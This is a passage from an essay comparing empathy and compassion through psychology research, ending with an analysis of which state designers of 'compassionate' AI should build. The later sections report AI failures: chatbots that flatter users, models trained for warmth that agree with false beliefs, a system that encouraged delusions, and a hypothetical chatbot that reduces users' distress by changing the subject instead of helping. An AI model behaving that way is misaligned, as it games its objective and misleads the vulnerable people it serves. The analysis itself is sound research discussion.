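Bloom and Prinz also object that empathy favours people who are close, similar or appealing. Bloom cites the scans of football fans watching rivals in pain, and Prinz mentions "cuteness effects". *Empathy-motivated helping* (2006) found that empathy had a stronger effect on people's willingness to help when the person in need belonged to their own cultural group. The same difference appeared with groups created in the laboratory, so it doesn't require a long history of rivalry.

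Empathy can also lead people to support harmful policies. Suppose a vaccine makes one girl fatally ill. People can feel for her and her parents, but not for the children who would have died without the vaccine, because nobody knows who they are. Bloom thinks officials would probably stop the programme even if it was saving lives. He also cites a real Massachusetts scheme that gave prisoners temporary leave. It ended after a prisoner called Willie Horton committed an assault and a rape while on leave, although Bloom says analyses at the time suggested the scheme was reducing crime overall.

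Bloom's last argument is that empathy with victims feeds cruelty towards the people thought responsible, an idea he credits to Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century philosopher and economist. Lynch mobs in the American South often acted on stories about white women who had been raped, and politicians who want a war tell stories about the enemy's victims. Bloom's own laboratory told people a made-up story about kidnappers in Egypt or Kenya who tortured and killed journalists, then offered possible American government responses that went as far as a ground invasion. More empathic participants wanted a more aggressive response. This is only a correlation, and people who score high on empathy may react more strongly to most things, including cruelty.

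Prinz adds that empathy doesn't motivate people much. In *The Moral Importance of Reflective Empathy*, Persson and Savulescu (2017) reply that this is hard to reconcile with his other complaints, because a feeling that barely motivated anyone would do little harm by being biased. Prinz might answer that empathy motivates people only when helping requires little sacrifice. Participants gave up nothing by moving Sheri up the list, whereas taking Elaine's shocks would have hurt. That answer would preserve his claim, but it would also make empathy less dangerous than Bloom fears.

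### One girl or three million people

The best-known evidence that people care more about individuals than about numbers comes from an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007. *Why Don’t People Help Others More?* describes how people paid for taking part in a study could give some of the money to Save the Children. One group read that food shortages in Malawi were affecting more than three million children. Another saw a photograph of Rokia, a desperately poor seven-year-old girl, and read that their gift would change her life for the better.

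People who read only about Rokia gave an average of $2.38 out of $5, while those who read only the statistics gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43. Learning that millions of children shared Rokia's problem seems to have made people care less about her.

The effect is much less reliable than you would expect from its fame. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled the research in 2016 and found a correlation of only about 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. The correlation was larger for a single photographed child living in poverty, like Rokia. But in 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the Rokia experiment with about a thousand people and found no effect. Charities may well raise more money with some photographs than with statistics, but it isn't a general rule that people give more to one identified victim than to many.

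Research on "compassion fade" addresses a slightly different question, which is whether people help less as the number of victims grows. Helping less can mean giving less per victim or giving less in total, and the two are easy to confuse. A donor who would give $10 to help one child and $15 to help eight gives much less per child but more in total. If she would give only $7 to help eight, her total gift falls as more children need help. Only this second pattern is clearly perverse, since a person with limited money can't increase every gift in proportion to the number of people in need.

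Experiments have found the second pattern. Ezra Markowitz and colleagues asked people to donate to save either one panda or eight. People who weren't environmentalists gave considerably more for the single panda, while environmentalists gave about the same for both. In a similar experiment about helping children, people gave more for one child than for two, although they thought their money was about as likely to improve the children's lives in either case. Feelings might explain why they gave more for one child, since calculation doesn't.

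Slovic thinks people's feelings fade as the number of victims rises because they can picture one victim vividly but a crowd only vaguely. In 2011, Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne suggested instead that people hold their feelings down because they expect caring about many victims to be expensive or overwhelming. They tested this by presenting people with either one suffering child or eight. People felt less for the eight children than for the one only if they expected the researchers to ask them for money. The drop also appeared mainly in people who were good at controlling their emotions.

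If Cameron and Payne are right, people can feel for eight children but often avoid doing so. This resembles taking the easy exit in the Elaine experiments, except that people escape by avoiding the feeling rather than by leaving the room. A charity could then do better by asking for less, or by making it clearer that a small gift is enough, than by hiding the number of victims. The insensitivity to numbers that Bloom criticizes in empathy would also look less like a fixed limit of the mind.

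### What rational compassion would do better

Bloom agrees with the philosopher David Hume that people need some emotional push as well as reasoning, and he thinks compassion can supply it. Yale Alumni Magazine's *The dark side of empathy* quotes an earlier essay in which he describes compassion as "a more distanced love and kindness and concern for others". Under "rational compassion", a person cares about others' welfare without sharing their pain, and uses evidence and principles of fairness to decide how to help.

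Someone who meets a child beggar in a poor country might feel the child's misery and hand over money. Bloom says such donations can support gangs that enslave and maim children. A rationally compassionate person would care about the child too, but ask what happens to the money and perhaps give it to a charity instead.

Bloom also argues that compassion can be more diffuse than empathy. People can only share the feelings of a particular person, real or imaginary, but they can care about victims of climate change who haven't been born yet. The difference is real, because you could sensibly say you were concerned about ten million future people, but it would be odd to say you felt their pain.

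However, several of the main findings cited against empathy, including the Sheri experiment, are about compassion. In his talk, Bloom describes the instruction as "Feel her pain", but the experimenters asked people to imagine how Sheri felt, and they set out to arouse empathic concern, Batson's term for compassion. Batson and his colleagues described the conflict as one between compassion and justice. Some participants may also have shared Sheri's distress, but the experiment can't show that this led them to move her up the list.

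Compassion is also partial in the way Prinz complains about. Batson's students didn't favour the Kayla who resembled them, but their extra concern for a child or a puppy looks very much like a cuteness effect. Persson and Savulescu argue that compassion and concern are as biased as empathy and as insensitive to the number of people affected. People feel more of both for friends than for strangers, and more for one identifiable person than for an anonymous crowd.

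Batson and Ahmad (2009), in *Empathy-induced altruism*, reviewed research on social dilemmas, in which what is best for an individual conflicts with what is best for the group. They concluded that concern for one person can sometimes threaten the common good more than self-interest does. For example, a compassionate hospital manager might be ashamed to take money from the drugs budget for herself but feel virtuous about diverting it to a patient she has met.

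The criticism that empathy is short-sighted applies less to compassion. Batson describes an experiment by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which helping someone benefited them in the short term but could harm them in the long term. People who felt more concern for the person in need helped less when they knew about the harm. We would expect this if their aim was the person's welfare rather than the pleasure of giving. But the experiment involved only one person in need, so it doesn't show that compassion helps people weigh one person's needs against another's.

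There is less evidence on cruelty. In the Wisconsin experiments, people trained in compassion spent more to help the victim of an unfair offer and did not detectably spend more to punish the offender. This is mildly encouraging, but the offence was an unfair split of a few dollars, and compassion for a murdered child's parents might have a very different effect on how someone wants to treat the killer.

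Studies of moral dilemmas also link empathic concern to greater reluctance to sacrifice one person for many. In *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, 508 people decided whether to proceed with a transplant that would sacrifice one person to save others. The 17% who said yes averaged 19.9 on Davis's empathic concern scale, against 24.5 for the rest, but the two groups did not differ in perspective-taking or personal distress. *Turning off the empathy switch* measured what people felt during such dilemmas. Both lower concern and higher distress were associated with more willingness to make the sacrifice.

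These results could be further evidence that compassion is insensitive to numbers, but they bear on Bloom's argument only if sacrificing the patient is the right answer, which is far from obvious. Most people think a doctor must never kill a patient for his organs, however many lives it would save, and a concerned person may be taking that seriously.

Rational compassion therefore gets much of its advantage from being rational. If a nurse follows a rule to treat the patient in the worst pain first, the man at the end of the ward is protected whether she shares her patients' pain or only feels concern for them. Bloom himself thinks social arrangements are a better remedy for empathy's biases than individual effort, and compares them to the social norms that make racist bias shameful. Such arrangements would also work against biases in compassion.

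Persson and Savulescu would go further and use reason to direct empathy. They define empathy as vividly imagining what another person feels, which people can do on purpose. Someone who hears that she will be in severe pain next year may hardly react, but she can remind herself that the pain will be just as real when it comes and try to imagine it. She can make the same effort for a person whose appearance puts her off. When a disaster has thousands of victims, she can imagine the suffering of one, chosen arbitrarily, and then remind herself that each of the others suffers as much.

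Persson and Savulescu's definition makes this more plausible, since imagining a feeling is easier to control than having one. But they concede that the resulting concern will be weaker than spontaneous concern, and the Rokia experiment gives a reason for caution. People who saw Rokia's photograph and also learned about the millions of other hungry children had exactly what Persson and Savulescu recommend, yet they gave less than people who saw only her photograph. In another experiment by the same team, people who had just done some arithmetic gave less for Rokia but no more for the statistical victims. Reasoning can therefore make people fairer by reducing their help for the favoured person, without increasing their help for anyone else.

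### Choosing not to feel

The psychologist Jamil Zaki argues that people often choose how much empathy to feel, whereas the dispute so far has treated it as something that happens to them. They avoid empathy when they expect it to be painful or expensive, or when they are competing with the other person. They seek it out when they expect it to feel good, to bring them closer to someone or to make them look kind. They can do either by deciding where to go, what to pay attention to and how to interpret what they see. On this account, a man who crosses the road to avoid a beggar does so because he expects to empathise with him.

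If people feel little for outsiders because they don't want to, the fault may lie in their attitudes, and they could feel more if they wanted to. That also makes empathy's biases harder to excuse.

Cameron and colleagues measured such choices in a series of experiments published in 2019. Participants repeatedly chose between two decks of cards picturing people, such as child refugees. With one deck they had to feel what the person was feeling, and with the other they only had to describe the person's appearance. They chose the empathy deck only about a third of the time. They avoided it even when the people in the pictures looked happy, so a wish to escape distress can't be the whole explanation. Participants also found empathy more effortful than description, and those who found it harder avoided it more.

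Drawing on the work of Singer and Ricard, Bloom says that empathy exhausts people while compassion "charges you up". If that were true of ordinary compassion, people should welcome a chance to feel it. Julian Scheffer, Cameron and Michael Inzlicht tested this in 2022 by giving people a similar choice. People mostly avoided compassion, and they rated it as more mentally demanding than either empathy or staying detached. They avoided it less, and found it less effortful, when it was for people they were close to.

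This fairly directly challenges the view that compassion is the easy alternative. The participants were untrained, though, and Ricard may find compassion effortless after decades of practice. People also avoid most kinds of mental effort when they can, and turning down a card in an experiment isn't the same as turning away from somebody who needs help. But if a policy relies on ordinary people to feel compassion for distant strangers, we should expect many of them to avoid it, much as they avoid empathy. We should also expect the bias that compassion was meant to remove, because people will be most willing to feel it for those close to them.

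Such choices can be changed, at least for a while. In pilot studies for an experiment from 2026, praise from peers made people more likely to take on a task that required empathy, apparently because the praise made them happier. Feeling empathy for one person can also change how people see others in the same group. *Empathy and Attitudes* (Batson, Polycarpou and colleagues, 1997) found that leading participants to feel for a young woman with AIDS or a homeless man improved their attitudes towards people with AIDS or homeless people in general. In a third experiment, feeling for a convicted murderer did not immediately improve participants' attitudes towards murderers, but those attitudes had improved when the researchers asked again a week or two later.

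So focusing on one person can also help others. "Empathy" here again means concern, and a better attitude towards homeless people doesn't by itself give any of them a bed. Still, this is hard to reconcile with the view that focusing on one person always disadvantages everyone else. Whether it does probably depends on the situation. If there is only one place at the front of a queue, giving it to Sheri makes another child wait, but people can think better of a whole group without taking anything from anyone else.

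### People who understand but do not care

Some defenders of empathy point to people who seem to lack it. Psychopaths can be good at working out what others think and want. In his exchange with Batson, de Waal cited the fraudster Bernie Madoff as someone who understood people well enough to exploit them but had no emotional interest in them. If understanding alone doesn't make people care, something else has to, and affective empathy is an obvious candidate.

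Bloom accepts that con men and torturers can be excellent at perspective-taking, and he denies that compassion depends on empathy. Persson and Savulescu object that they find no explanation in his book of where compassion does come from. They suggest that it comes from imagining what others feel. Pain makes people want it to end, so vividly imagining someone else's pain should produce a weaker wish for that person's pain to end. This would also explain why compassion and empathy have the same biases.

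A shared dependence on attention would explain this just as well. People notice suffering that is near them and easy to picture, and they have to notice it before they can share it or care about it. Bloom also draws a reply from developmental psychology, arguing that toddlers already show plenty of kindness and concern, while the kind of empathy he objects to develops later and less reliably, so compassion may come first.

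Studying psychopaths can't settle which of these views is right, because they tend to show little compassion, guilt or self-control as well as little shared feeling. Bloom says that aggression and poor self-control predict whether a psychopath will reoffend, and that low empathy does not. Even if he is right, this concerns what makes people violent rather than what makes them care, and a person can avoid harming others without ever helping them.

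In a 2013 study by Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and others, psychopathic offenders watched films of other people's hands in painful or affectionate situations. They showed weaker responses than other men in brain regions involved in experiencing such situations firsthand. When the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, the difference shrank considerably. This fits Zaki's idea that empathy is partly a choice. A scan can't establish that their brain activity reflected shared feeling, but if it did, the result would also mean that being able to share pain isn't enough to make someone compassionate.

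### Strangers' kidneys and effective charities

People who give a kidney to a stranger are at the other extreme. They don't choose a recipient because of her face or her story, yet their brain responses to a stranger's pain already suggested that they aren't unfeeling. We would expect them to be rather unfeeling if strong feelings for others made people partial.

*Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) compared organ donors of this kind with effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible. Some of the movement's leading thinkers distrust empathy for much the same reasons as Bloom. The table compares both groups with ordinary adults.

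| | Ordinary adults | Effective altruists | Organ donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 176 | 119 | 65 |
| Share of income given to charity | 3.7% | 15.6% | 10.5% |
| Empathic concern | – | No clear difference from ordinary adults | Higher than ordinary adults |
| Reasoning problems | – | Better on both tests | Worse on one test, better on the other |

The effective altruists come close to Bloom's ideal. They reported about as much concern as other people, reasoned better and gave away the largest share of their income. But the organ donors were also much more generous than ordinary adults, and they stood out most clearly for how much they felt. In a task where people could keep a small sum or give a larger one to someone else, from close friends to distant strangers, the donors gave even more than the effective altruists.

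Law and colleagues also tested whether empathy and reasoning each predicted generosity within each group when the other was held constant, and both often did. For example, effective altruists and organ donors who scored higher on either empathy or reasoning sent more money to effective charities. Among ordinary adults, empathy was generally the better predictor of impartial and effective giving.

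Law and colleagues conclude that arguments against empathy may be misguided, but their "empathy" score doesn't measure what Bloom argues against. It combines empathic concern, awareness of one's own emotions and low levels of psychopathic traits. The researchers dropped the questionnaire on empathy for outsiders and the test of recognising emotions because these didn't fit well with the other measures. Bloom could therefore accept most of the results as evidence that compassion and reasoning work well together. The results are much harder to reconcile with the view that compassion is as parochial as empathy, because people with more concern for others were, if anything, more impartial.

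However, these are correlations that compare more compassionate people with less compassionate ones. In the Sheri experiment, researchers changed what people felt about one child and then asked them to choose between her and others. Both results can be true, because a generally compassionate administrator may give more to distant strangers than her colleagues do and still move a child up the list after hearing the child's story.

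A kidney also goes to one person, so donating one can't show that the donors consider how many people they help. On a questionnaire about how much they cared about doing the most good with their help, they scored lower than ordinary adults. Yet when Law and colleagues had them divide money between effective and ineffective causes over 16 rounds, the donors chose the effective cause more often than ordinary adults did.

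## Which state compassionate AI should copy

Designers of artificial intelligence may have more choice over how their systems react to suffering than people have over their own reactions, which training seems to change only partly. They could try to build a system that recognises suffering but is unaffected by it, one that suffers along with people, or one that works to make people better off. Several groups now propose "compassionate" or "empathic" AI, but they differ on which of these systems to build.

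In this section, a system has something like distress if another person's suffering raises a signal inside it and it works to lower that signal. It has something like concern if it works to improve that person's condition. Comparing the two under these definitions doesn't require deciding whether a machine can feel anything.

### What the proposals would build

In *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment*, Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues (2025) propose four Buddhist-inspired principles for AI, including "boundless care", which is unconditional care for the flourishing of all beings. They describe compassion as an orientation towards reducing suffering rather than a particular feeling, so their aim is compassion.

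The mechanism they suggest is closer to empathic distress. It uses active inference, a theory in which a system models the world and tries to keep the gap between its predictions and its observations small. The system gives each signal a "precision", the weight that signal gets in its predictions. Boundless care would give other people's distress extra precision, so their suffering would register as the system's own error.

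A system can close such a gap by changing either the world or its expectations. If it came to expect people to suffer, their suffering would no longer register as an error. Designers could prevent this by fixing the expectation that people are well. That fixed expectation would then make the system care, while the extra precision would only help it notice problems sooner.

Another of the four principles, "non-duality", would weaken the boundary between self and other, though the system would still distinguish its own actions from those of others. This resembles Cialdini's oneness more than any of the three states. Laukkonen and colleagues mention one existing method of this kind, which trains a language model to process inputs about itself and about others more similarly. The training reduced deception, but a model can be honest with people without giving anything up for them.

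They also found that prompting GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to reflect on the principles improved its score on the AILuminate benchmark, which tests whether a model resists requests designed to draw out dangerous or undesirable behaviour. The higher score is evidence that the model avoids harm better, but only weak evidence of compassion.

Other proposals model compassionate AI on the bodhisattva, a Buddhist figure committed to the welfare of all beings. Buddhistdoor Global's *Building Bodhisattvas* defines stress as a perceived mismatch between how things are and how they should be, and care as the concern to relieve it. It claims that a system becomes more intelligent by seeking out stress and less intelligent by avoiding it. The aim is again compassion, but on this account ignoring stress is also a way of caring about it, so the definition doesn't distinguish a nurse who stays with her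 patient from one who leaves. The supposed loss of intelligence is a weak safeguard, because large language models became very capable without developing care, as Sullberg acknowledges in *Engineering Compassion*.

Sullberg comes closer to Singer's distinction between compassion and distress. Sullberg argues that a compassionate system should be able to model someone's stress and act on it "without being coupled to it", so that it stays stable even when it can't help. Sullberg also treats pity and sentimentality as what Buddhists call "near enemies" of compassion, states that look like it but aren't. But Sullberg also writes that agents should respond to another's stress "as bearing on one's own", which sounds more like sharing it.

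*Compassionate AI for Moral Decision-Making, Health, and Well-Being* (Graves and Compson, 2024) is mainly about health care, especially for people who have dementia or are dying. It divides compassion into five elements: recognising suffering, understanding that everyone suffers, feeling for the person, tolerating the uncomfortable feelings this causes, and being motivated to help. Software can already read some emotions from faces and voices, though recognising suffering is harder. The feelings are the most controversial part, and Graves and Compson set out two positions on them.

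Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023) take the first position, arguing that AI must be fully empathic to avoid behaving like a sociopath, and may need at least a stand-in for suffering. On the second position, motivation is more basic than feeling, so a compassionate system needs a way to detect suffering and a motive to relieve it, but may not need to share anyone's pain.

Supporters of the first position can point to psychopaths, who often understand other people well without caring about them. An agent like that has no reason to give anything up for others, and a very powerful one needn't fear punishment either. If the agent shared other people's feelings, their suffering would hurt it too. It could then use reasoning to extend its help to people it never meets.

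This argument assumes that the agent starts out caring only about itself. A designer may be able to include other people's welfare among its goals from the beginning, in which case the agent needs no selfish reason to help. Engineers don't write a language model's goals line by line, and training may produce hidden goals they didn't intend. But if they can't reliably give a system a goal, they probably can't reliably give it a feeling that leads to the right goal either.

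*Artificial Empathy* (Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan, 2026) describes the least emotional of these proposals. Its system watches a small grid and works out which moving thing is an agent and what it is trying to do, using what the system learned from playing a different game itself. It learned to imitate an agent heading for the edge of the grid, even when a decoy was moving at random. This is a simple kind of perspective-taking. Kuhn and colleagues eventually want the system to combine the other agent's aims with its own, which they describe as a tendency to care. But someone's aims can differ from what is good for them, as a gambler's often do, and a system that adopted those aims would help with harmful ones too.

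### Two agents and one supply of food

Simulations can partly test whether help requires shared feeling or only a motive. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) describes a simulation based on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and at each step either eats or passes some to its Partner, who can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

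The Possessor learns by trial and error to lower its "drive", a number that measures how far it is from the energy level it needs. Yoshida and Man compared four versions:

1. The Possessor's drive depended only on its own energy.
2. The Possessor could also see the Partner's energy, but its drive was unchanged. They call this cognitive empathy, another name for perspective-taking.
3. The Possessor could not see the Partner's energy, but its drive included half of the Partner's: D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner. They call this affective empathy.
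4. The Possessor could see the Partner's energy and had the combined drive.

In the first two versions the Possessor rarely passed food, and seeing that the Partner was hungry made no useful difference. In the last two it kept both agents fed. The third version passed food very often because it couldn't tell when the Partner needed it, while the fourth was better at passing food when the Partner's energy was low. The results were similar in two larger worlds where agents had to carry the food.

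The arithmetic explains why. In this simulation an agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner low. Passing food lowers the Partner's drive by about 2.94. If the Possessor passes instead of eating, it also takes a 10% chance that its own drive will rise by 2.94, an expected cost of about 0.29. With the combined drive, half of the Partner's improvement counts, which is 1.47, so passing is worthwhile. Without it, the Possessor gets only the 0.29 cost, however clearly it can see that the Partner is hungry. When both are hungry, the combined drive favours eating first, because the Possessor's own improvement counts in full. (This looks only one step ahead, whereas the agents also learned from later rewards.)

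Yoshida and Man describe their agents as learning to feel as others feel, but the third version had nothing that corresponds to sharing a feeling in the moment. At each step it received information about its own energy but not the Partner's. The Partner's hunger affected the rewards during training, and the agent learned a generous habit from them. Once trained, it couldn't react differently to a hungry Partner and a full one. It therefore helped the Partner without being empathic by De Vignemont and Singer's definition.

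Only the two helpful versions had a motive to improve the Partner's condition, because it counted towards their goal. Yoshida and Man conclude that the minimal requirement is "an internalized motivation for the well-being of others". Man also co-wrote the 2023 paper arguing that AI must be fully empathic, but this simulation fits the rival position better. It doesn't show that shared feeling is useless, since in animals, sharing another's distress may be one way the other's needs come to matter.

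The simulation is also compatible with Sullberg's ideal of caring without being coupled, even though it relies on a mechanism its designers call coupling. The Partner's hunger counted in the Possessor's goal but did not drain the Possessor's energy. Similarly, a nurse can want her patient's pain to end without becoming less able to work.

In a final set of runs, the Possessor could no longer see the Partner's true energy, only five numbers representing the Partner's outward expression. It learned how its own energy produced its own expression, which let it infer the Partner's need from the Partner's expression. In one of the larger worlds, runs lasted about 350 steps on average when the Possessor only perceived the Partner's state, 2,147 steps when it had only the combined drive, and more than 2,600 when it had both the perception and the drive.

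The combined drive still helped in that world when the Possessor had never learned to read expressions and decoded them at random. Runs lasted 1,628 steps on average, though the results varied a lot. This did not happen in the simple food-sharing world, and Yoshida and Man can't fully explain why. The result suggests that reading someone accurately makes help more effective, but that a motive can produce some help even when the reading is poor.

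### When it is cheap to look away

None of these agents could look away from their partners, much like the distressed women who helped Elaine when it was hard to leave. The simulation therefore can't show whether an agent wants its partner to be well or only wants to stop perceiving its partner's need.

An invented example shows the difference between the two. Suppose the partner's drive is 1, and half of it counts for the agent, as in the simulation. Helping carries a penalty of 0.2 for the agent and reduces the partner's drive to 0. Looking away carries a penalty of 0.05 and leaves the partner as hungry as before. The agent picks the action with the lowest total.

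| Action | Total if only perceived distress counts | Total if the partner's actual state counts |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Look away | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Help | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The first agent looks away (0.05, against 0.20 for helping), and the second helps (0.20, against 0.55 for looking away). If looking away were impossible, both would help, and an observer could not tell them apart.

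Making the first agent more sensitive doesn't solve the problem, and may just give it a stronger reason to look away. If other people's distress counted ten times as much, the agent's penalty would be 5 for doing nothing but still only 0.05 for looking away. This is a difficulty for boundless care if such care is meant to come mostly from extra precision.

Like any machine, the second agent can only estimate its partner's actual state. But when it considers looking away, it predicts that its partner will still be hungry and counts that against the plan, while the first agent counts only the signals it expects to receive. Designers can make a system work like the second agent, at least in simple cases, by having it judge plans by their predicted effect on the person.

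### Understanding without concern

In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) distinguish between predicting what someone will do, sharing the person's feelings, and being concerned for the person's welfare. They leave out shared feeling and represent concern as a number, λ, from 0 for an agent that values only its own results to 1 for an agent that values only its partner's.

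Their agents play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The table shows how often pairs of identical agents both cooperated.

| Type of agent | Learns to predict its partner | λ | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | No | 0 | 0% |
| Understanding only | Yes | 0 | 0% |
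| Understanding and concern | Yes | 0.6 | 95% |

As in the food simulation, understanding the other agent was not enough to make agents care about it, and neither was planning further ahead. At λ = 0.3, agents that planned three moves ahead cooperated slightly less with similar partners. But against a partner that copied their previous move, looking two moves ahead instead of one raised their cooperation from 47% to 95%. Better planning made them respond more to which moves would bring the best results, given how much they already cared.

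The concerned agents kept cooperating while selfish partners defected, and lost badly, by almost 5 points per round. One concerned agent predicted a constant defector's moves almost perfectly and still earned nothing.

This follows from the payoffs. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability q, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is 5λ − q − 1. With λ at 0.6, that is 2 − q, which is positive whatever the partner does and largest when the partner is certain to defect. By cooperating with a defector, the agent loses 1 point and the defector gains 4, and the agent prefers this outcome because it gives its partner's points more weight than its own.

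Albarracin and colleagues suggest letting the agent lower its concern for partners who exploit it, much as Zaki thinks people regulate their empathy. This would protect the agent, but it could make an AI system care less about rude, difficult or confused people. For a system that serves the public, it seems better to keep the concern and limit what people can get by exploiting it. An AI hospital assistant could care about a patient who lies to get opioids and still refuse to prescribe them.

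### Which human problems would carry over

Burnout is the human problem least likely to affect a machine. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* that a conversation doesn't alter the trained network behind an AI companion, so the hundredth patient of the day gets the same network as the first. The link between distress and burnout in nurses is therefore a poor reason to avoid building distress into AI.

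There are possible exceptions. Earlier messages in a long conversation remain part of what the model processes, so an hour of despairing messages could affect its later replies. Designers might also give an agent needs of its own. In the largest of Yoshida and Man's worlds, an agent whose energy fell too low couldn't move until its partner fed it, so an agent that gave away too much food could have become unable to help anyone.

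Escape is much more likely to carry over to AI, because it doesn't depend on feelings. A company might train a chatbot to reduce the distress in its users' messages. Finding an evicted tenant somewhere to live takes a long time. Changing the subject, or answering in a way that makes people stop mentioning their problems, is quicker and would also reduce the distress in their messages. Sullberg describes a related failure, in which a system trained to keep people engaged flatters them at the expense of their interests.

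Favouritism could carry over too. A chatbot gets its information from the person using it, not from the other people its advice affects. If Sheri's father asked it to help get her to the front of the waiting list, it would have no information about the children she would pass. Sullberg notes that bias in training data can also lead a system to recommend different care for patients who differ only in race or income. The second of Graves and Compson's five elements, understanding that everyone suffers, is partly meant to stop an AI from relieving one person's suffering by making others much worse off. That requirement is sensible, but meeting it takes a fair procedure as well as concern for more people.

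Neglect of numbers is harder to predict. A machine can add up the needs of a million people without imagining any of them, so it doesn't have to care less as the crowd grows. But the result depends on the formula it uses to measure need. In Yoshida and Man's larger worlds, an agent's drive was the square of its distance from its ideal energy level. If a system added up this measure across several people, one person at a distance of 0.8 would count as 0.64. Ten people at 0.2 would count as only 0.40 together, although their combined shortfall is more than twice as large. Some people would welcome this priority for the worst off, and others would call it neglect of numbers, but the designer may have chosen the formula only because squares are convenient. A system that learned from human examples might also learn to care less as the number of people grows. Neither simulation can test these possibilities,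 because each agent had only one partner.

### Sounding warm

Making an AI sound caring is easier than copying empathy, empathic distress or compassion. A company can train a chatbot to sound caring without specifying what, if anything, the chatbot should try to achieve for the person. Many people say they feel cared for by AI companions, which are chatbots designed for a lasting relationship.

Fabes and colleagues argue that users are right to notice that an AI companion responds and adapts, but often wrong about why. For example, a separate program running on a timer may prompt the model to write a morning message asking how the user slept. The message can look like a sign of worry, but nobody was thinking about the user before the prompt.

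Training can make such systems agreeable as well as warm. Fabes and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Sharma and others in which five widely used AI assistants tended to tell users what they already believed. The human raters whose judgements guide this kind of training sometimes preferred a well-written answer that confirmed their beliefs to an accurate one.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to give warmer replies and compared them with the originals. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. A compassionate nurse might soften bad news for a frightened patient, but she wouldn't tell him that a dangerous treatment was safe.

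The training rewarded a tone of voice, so these results don't show that concern makes a system less accurate. A system that worked for people's welfare would have a reason to correct their mistakes.

### Five options compared

The options differ most in what the system would be trying to do.

| What to copy | What the system works towards | Does it help when looking away is cheap? |
|---|---|---|
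| Shared feeling | Unclear until designers add a motive | Depends on the motive |
| Distress | Lowering its own signal of others' suffering | No |
| Concern for welfare | Making the person better off | Yes, if helping is worth the cost |
| Understanding plus a goal | Whatever the goal is | Only if the goal requires it |
| Compassionate behaviour alone | Responses like those its training rewarded | Only if training covered such cases |

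Empathic distress is the worst state to copy. It can lead to helping when there is no way to escape the other person's suffering, but an AI system will often have a way to escape that its designers didn't foresee. Even if the system never burned out, it would always have a reason to avoid the people who suffer most.

The case for shared feeling is stronger. If engineers can't specify welfare well, a system that reacted to pain roughly as people do might notice harms that a formula misses. But if the feeling were real, its makers would have created something that suffers whenever its users do, possibly in millions of copies. If the feeling were only simulated, the system could mislead people who thought someone was sharing their grief. Graves and Compson report that critics of empathic AI in health care already object to simulated feeling as deceptive. They also cite evidence that some elderly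 people in Japan prefer robot carers because robots don't make them feel obliged to give anything back, so not every patient wants a machine that feels.

Compassionate behaviour alone may be enough for narrow tasks. A pill reminder can sound kind without any concern behind it. Relying on behaviour alone is riskier in open-ended conversations, where training can't cover every situation and a user may be in danger without saying so. Sullberg gives the example of GPT-4o in 2025, which missed warning signs and encouraged some users' delusions.

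The two remaining options are concern for another's welfare, and understanding combined with a goal. In people these are clearly different, since a con man understands his victim and has a goal but isn't concerned for the victim's welfare. In a machine they become hard to tell apart once the goal is the other person's welfare. Such a system would have the motive that defines compassion, with or without the warmth that usually comes with it in people. This looks like the best option on present evidence, because it is the closest to what worked in both simulations and doesn't depend on settling whether machines can feel.

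A compassionate AI still needs good perspective-taking, because an agent that can't tell who is hungry wastes food. It needs rules of fairness for the same reason Bloom's rational compassion does. It also needs to respect what people want for themselves. A system that is sure of what is good for a patient could lead to what Graves and Compson, quoting the ethicist Angeliki Kerasidou, call paternalism by algorithm. They recommend systems that allow for patients' differing values, so that one patient could choose more pain relief and another more time awake with her family.

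The evidence for this choice comes from very simple worlds, where welfare is an energy level or a number of points. Human welfare is much harder to measure, and a system that pursues a bad measure of it could do harm very persistently. Batson's method would be a useful check on more realistic systems. Researchers could give an AI assistant a difficult user in real need and a permitted way to hand the conversation to someone who won't help. They could vary how easy it is to leave, and compare how caring the assistant sounds with how often it stays.
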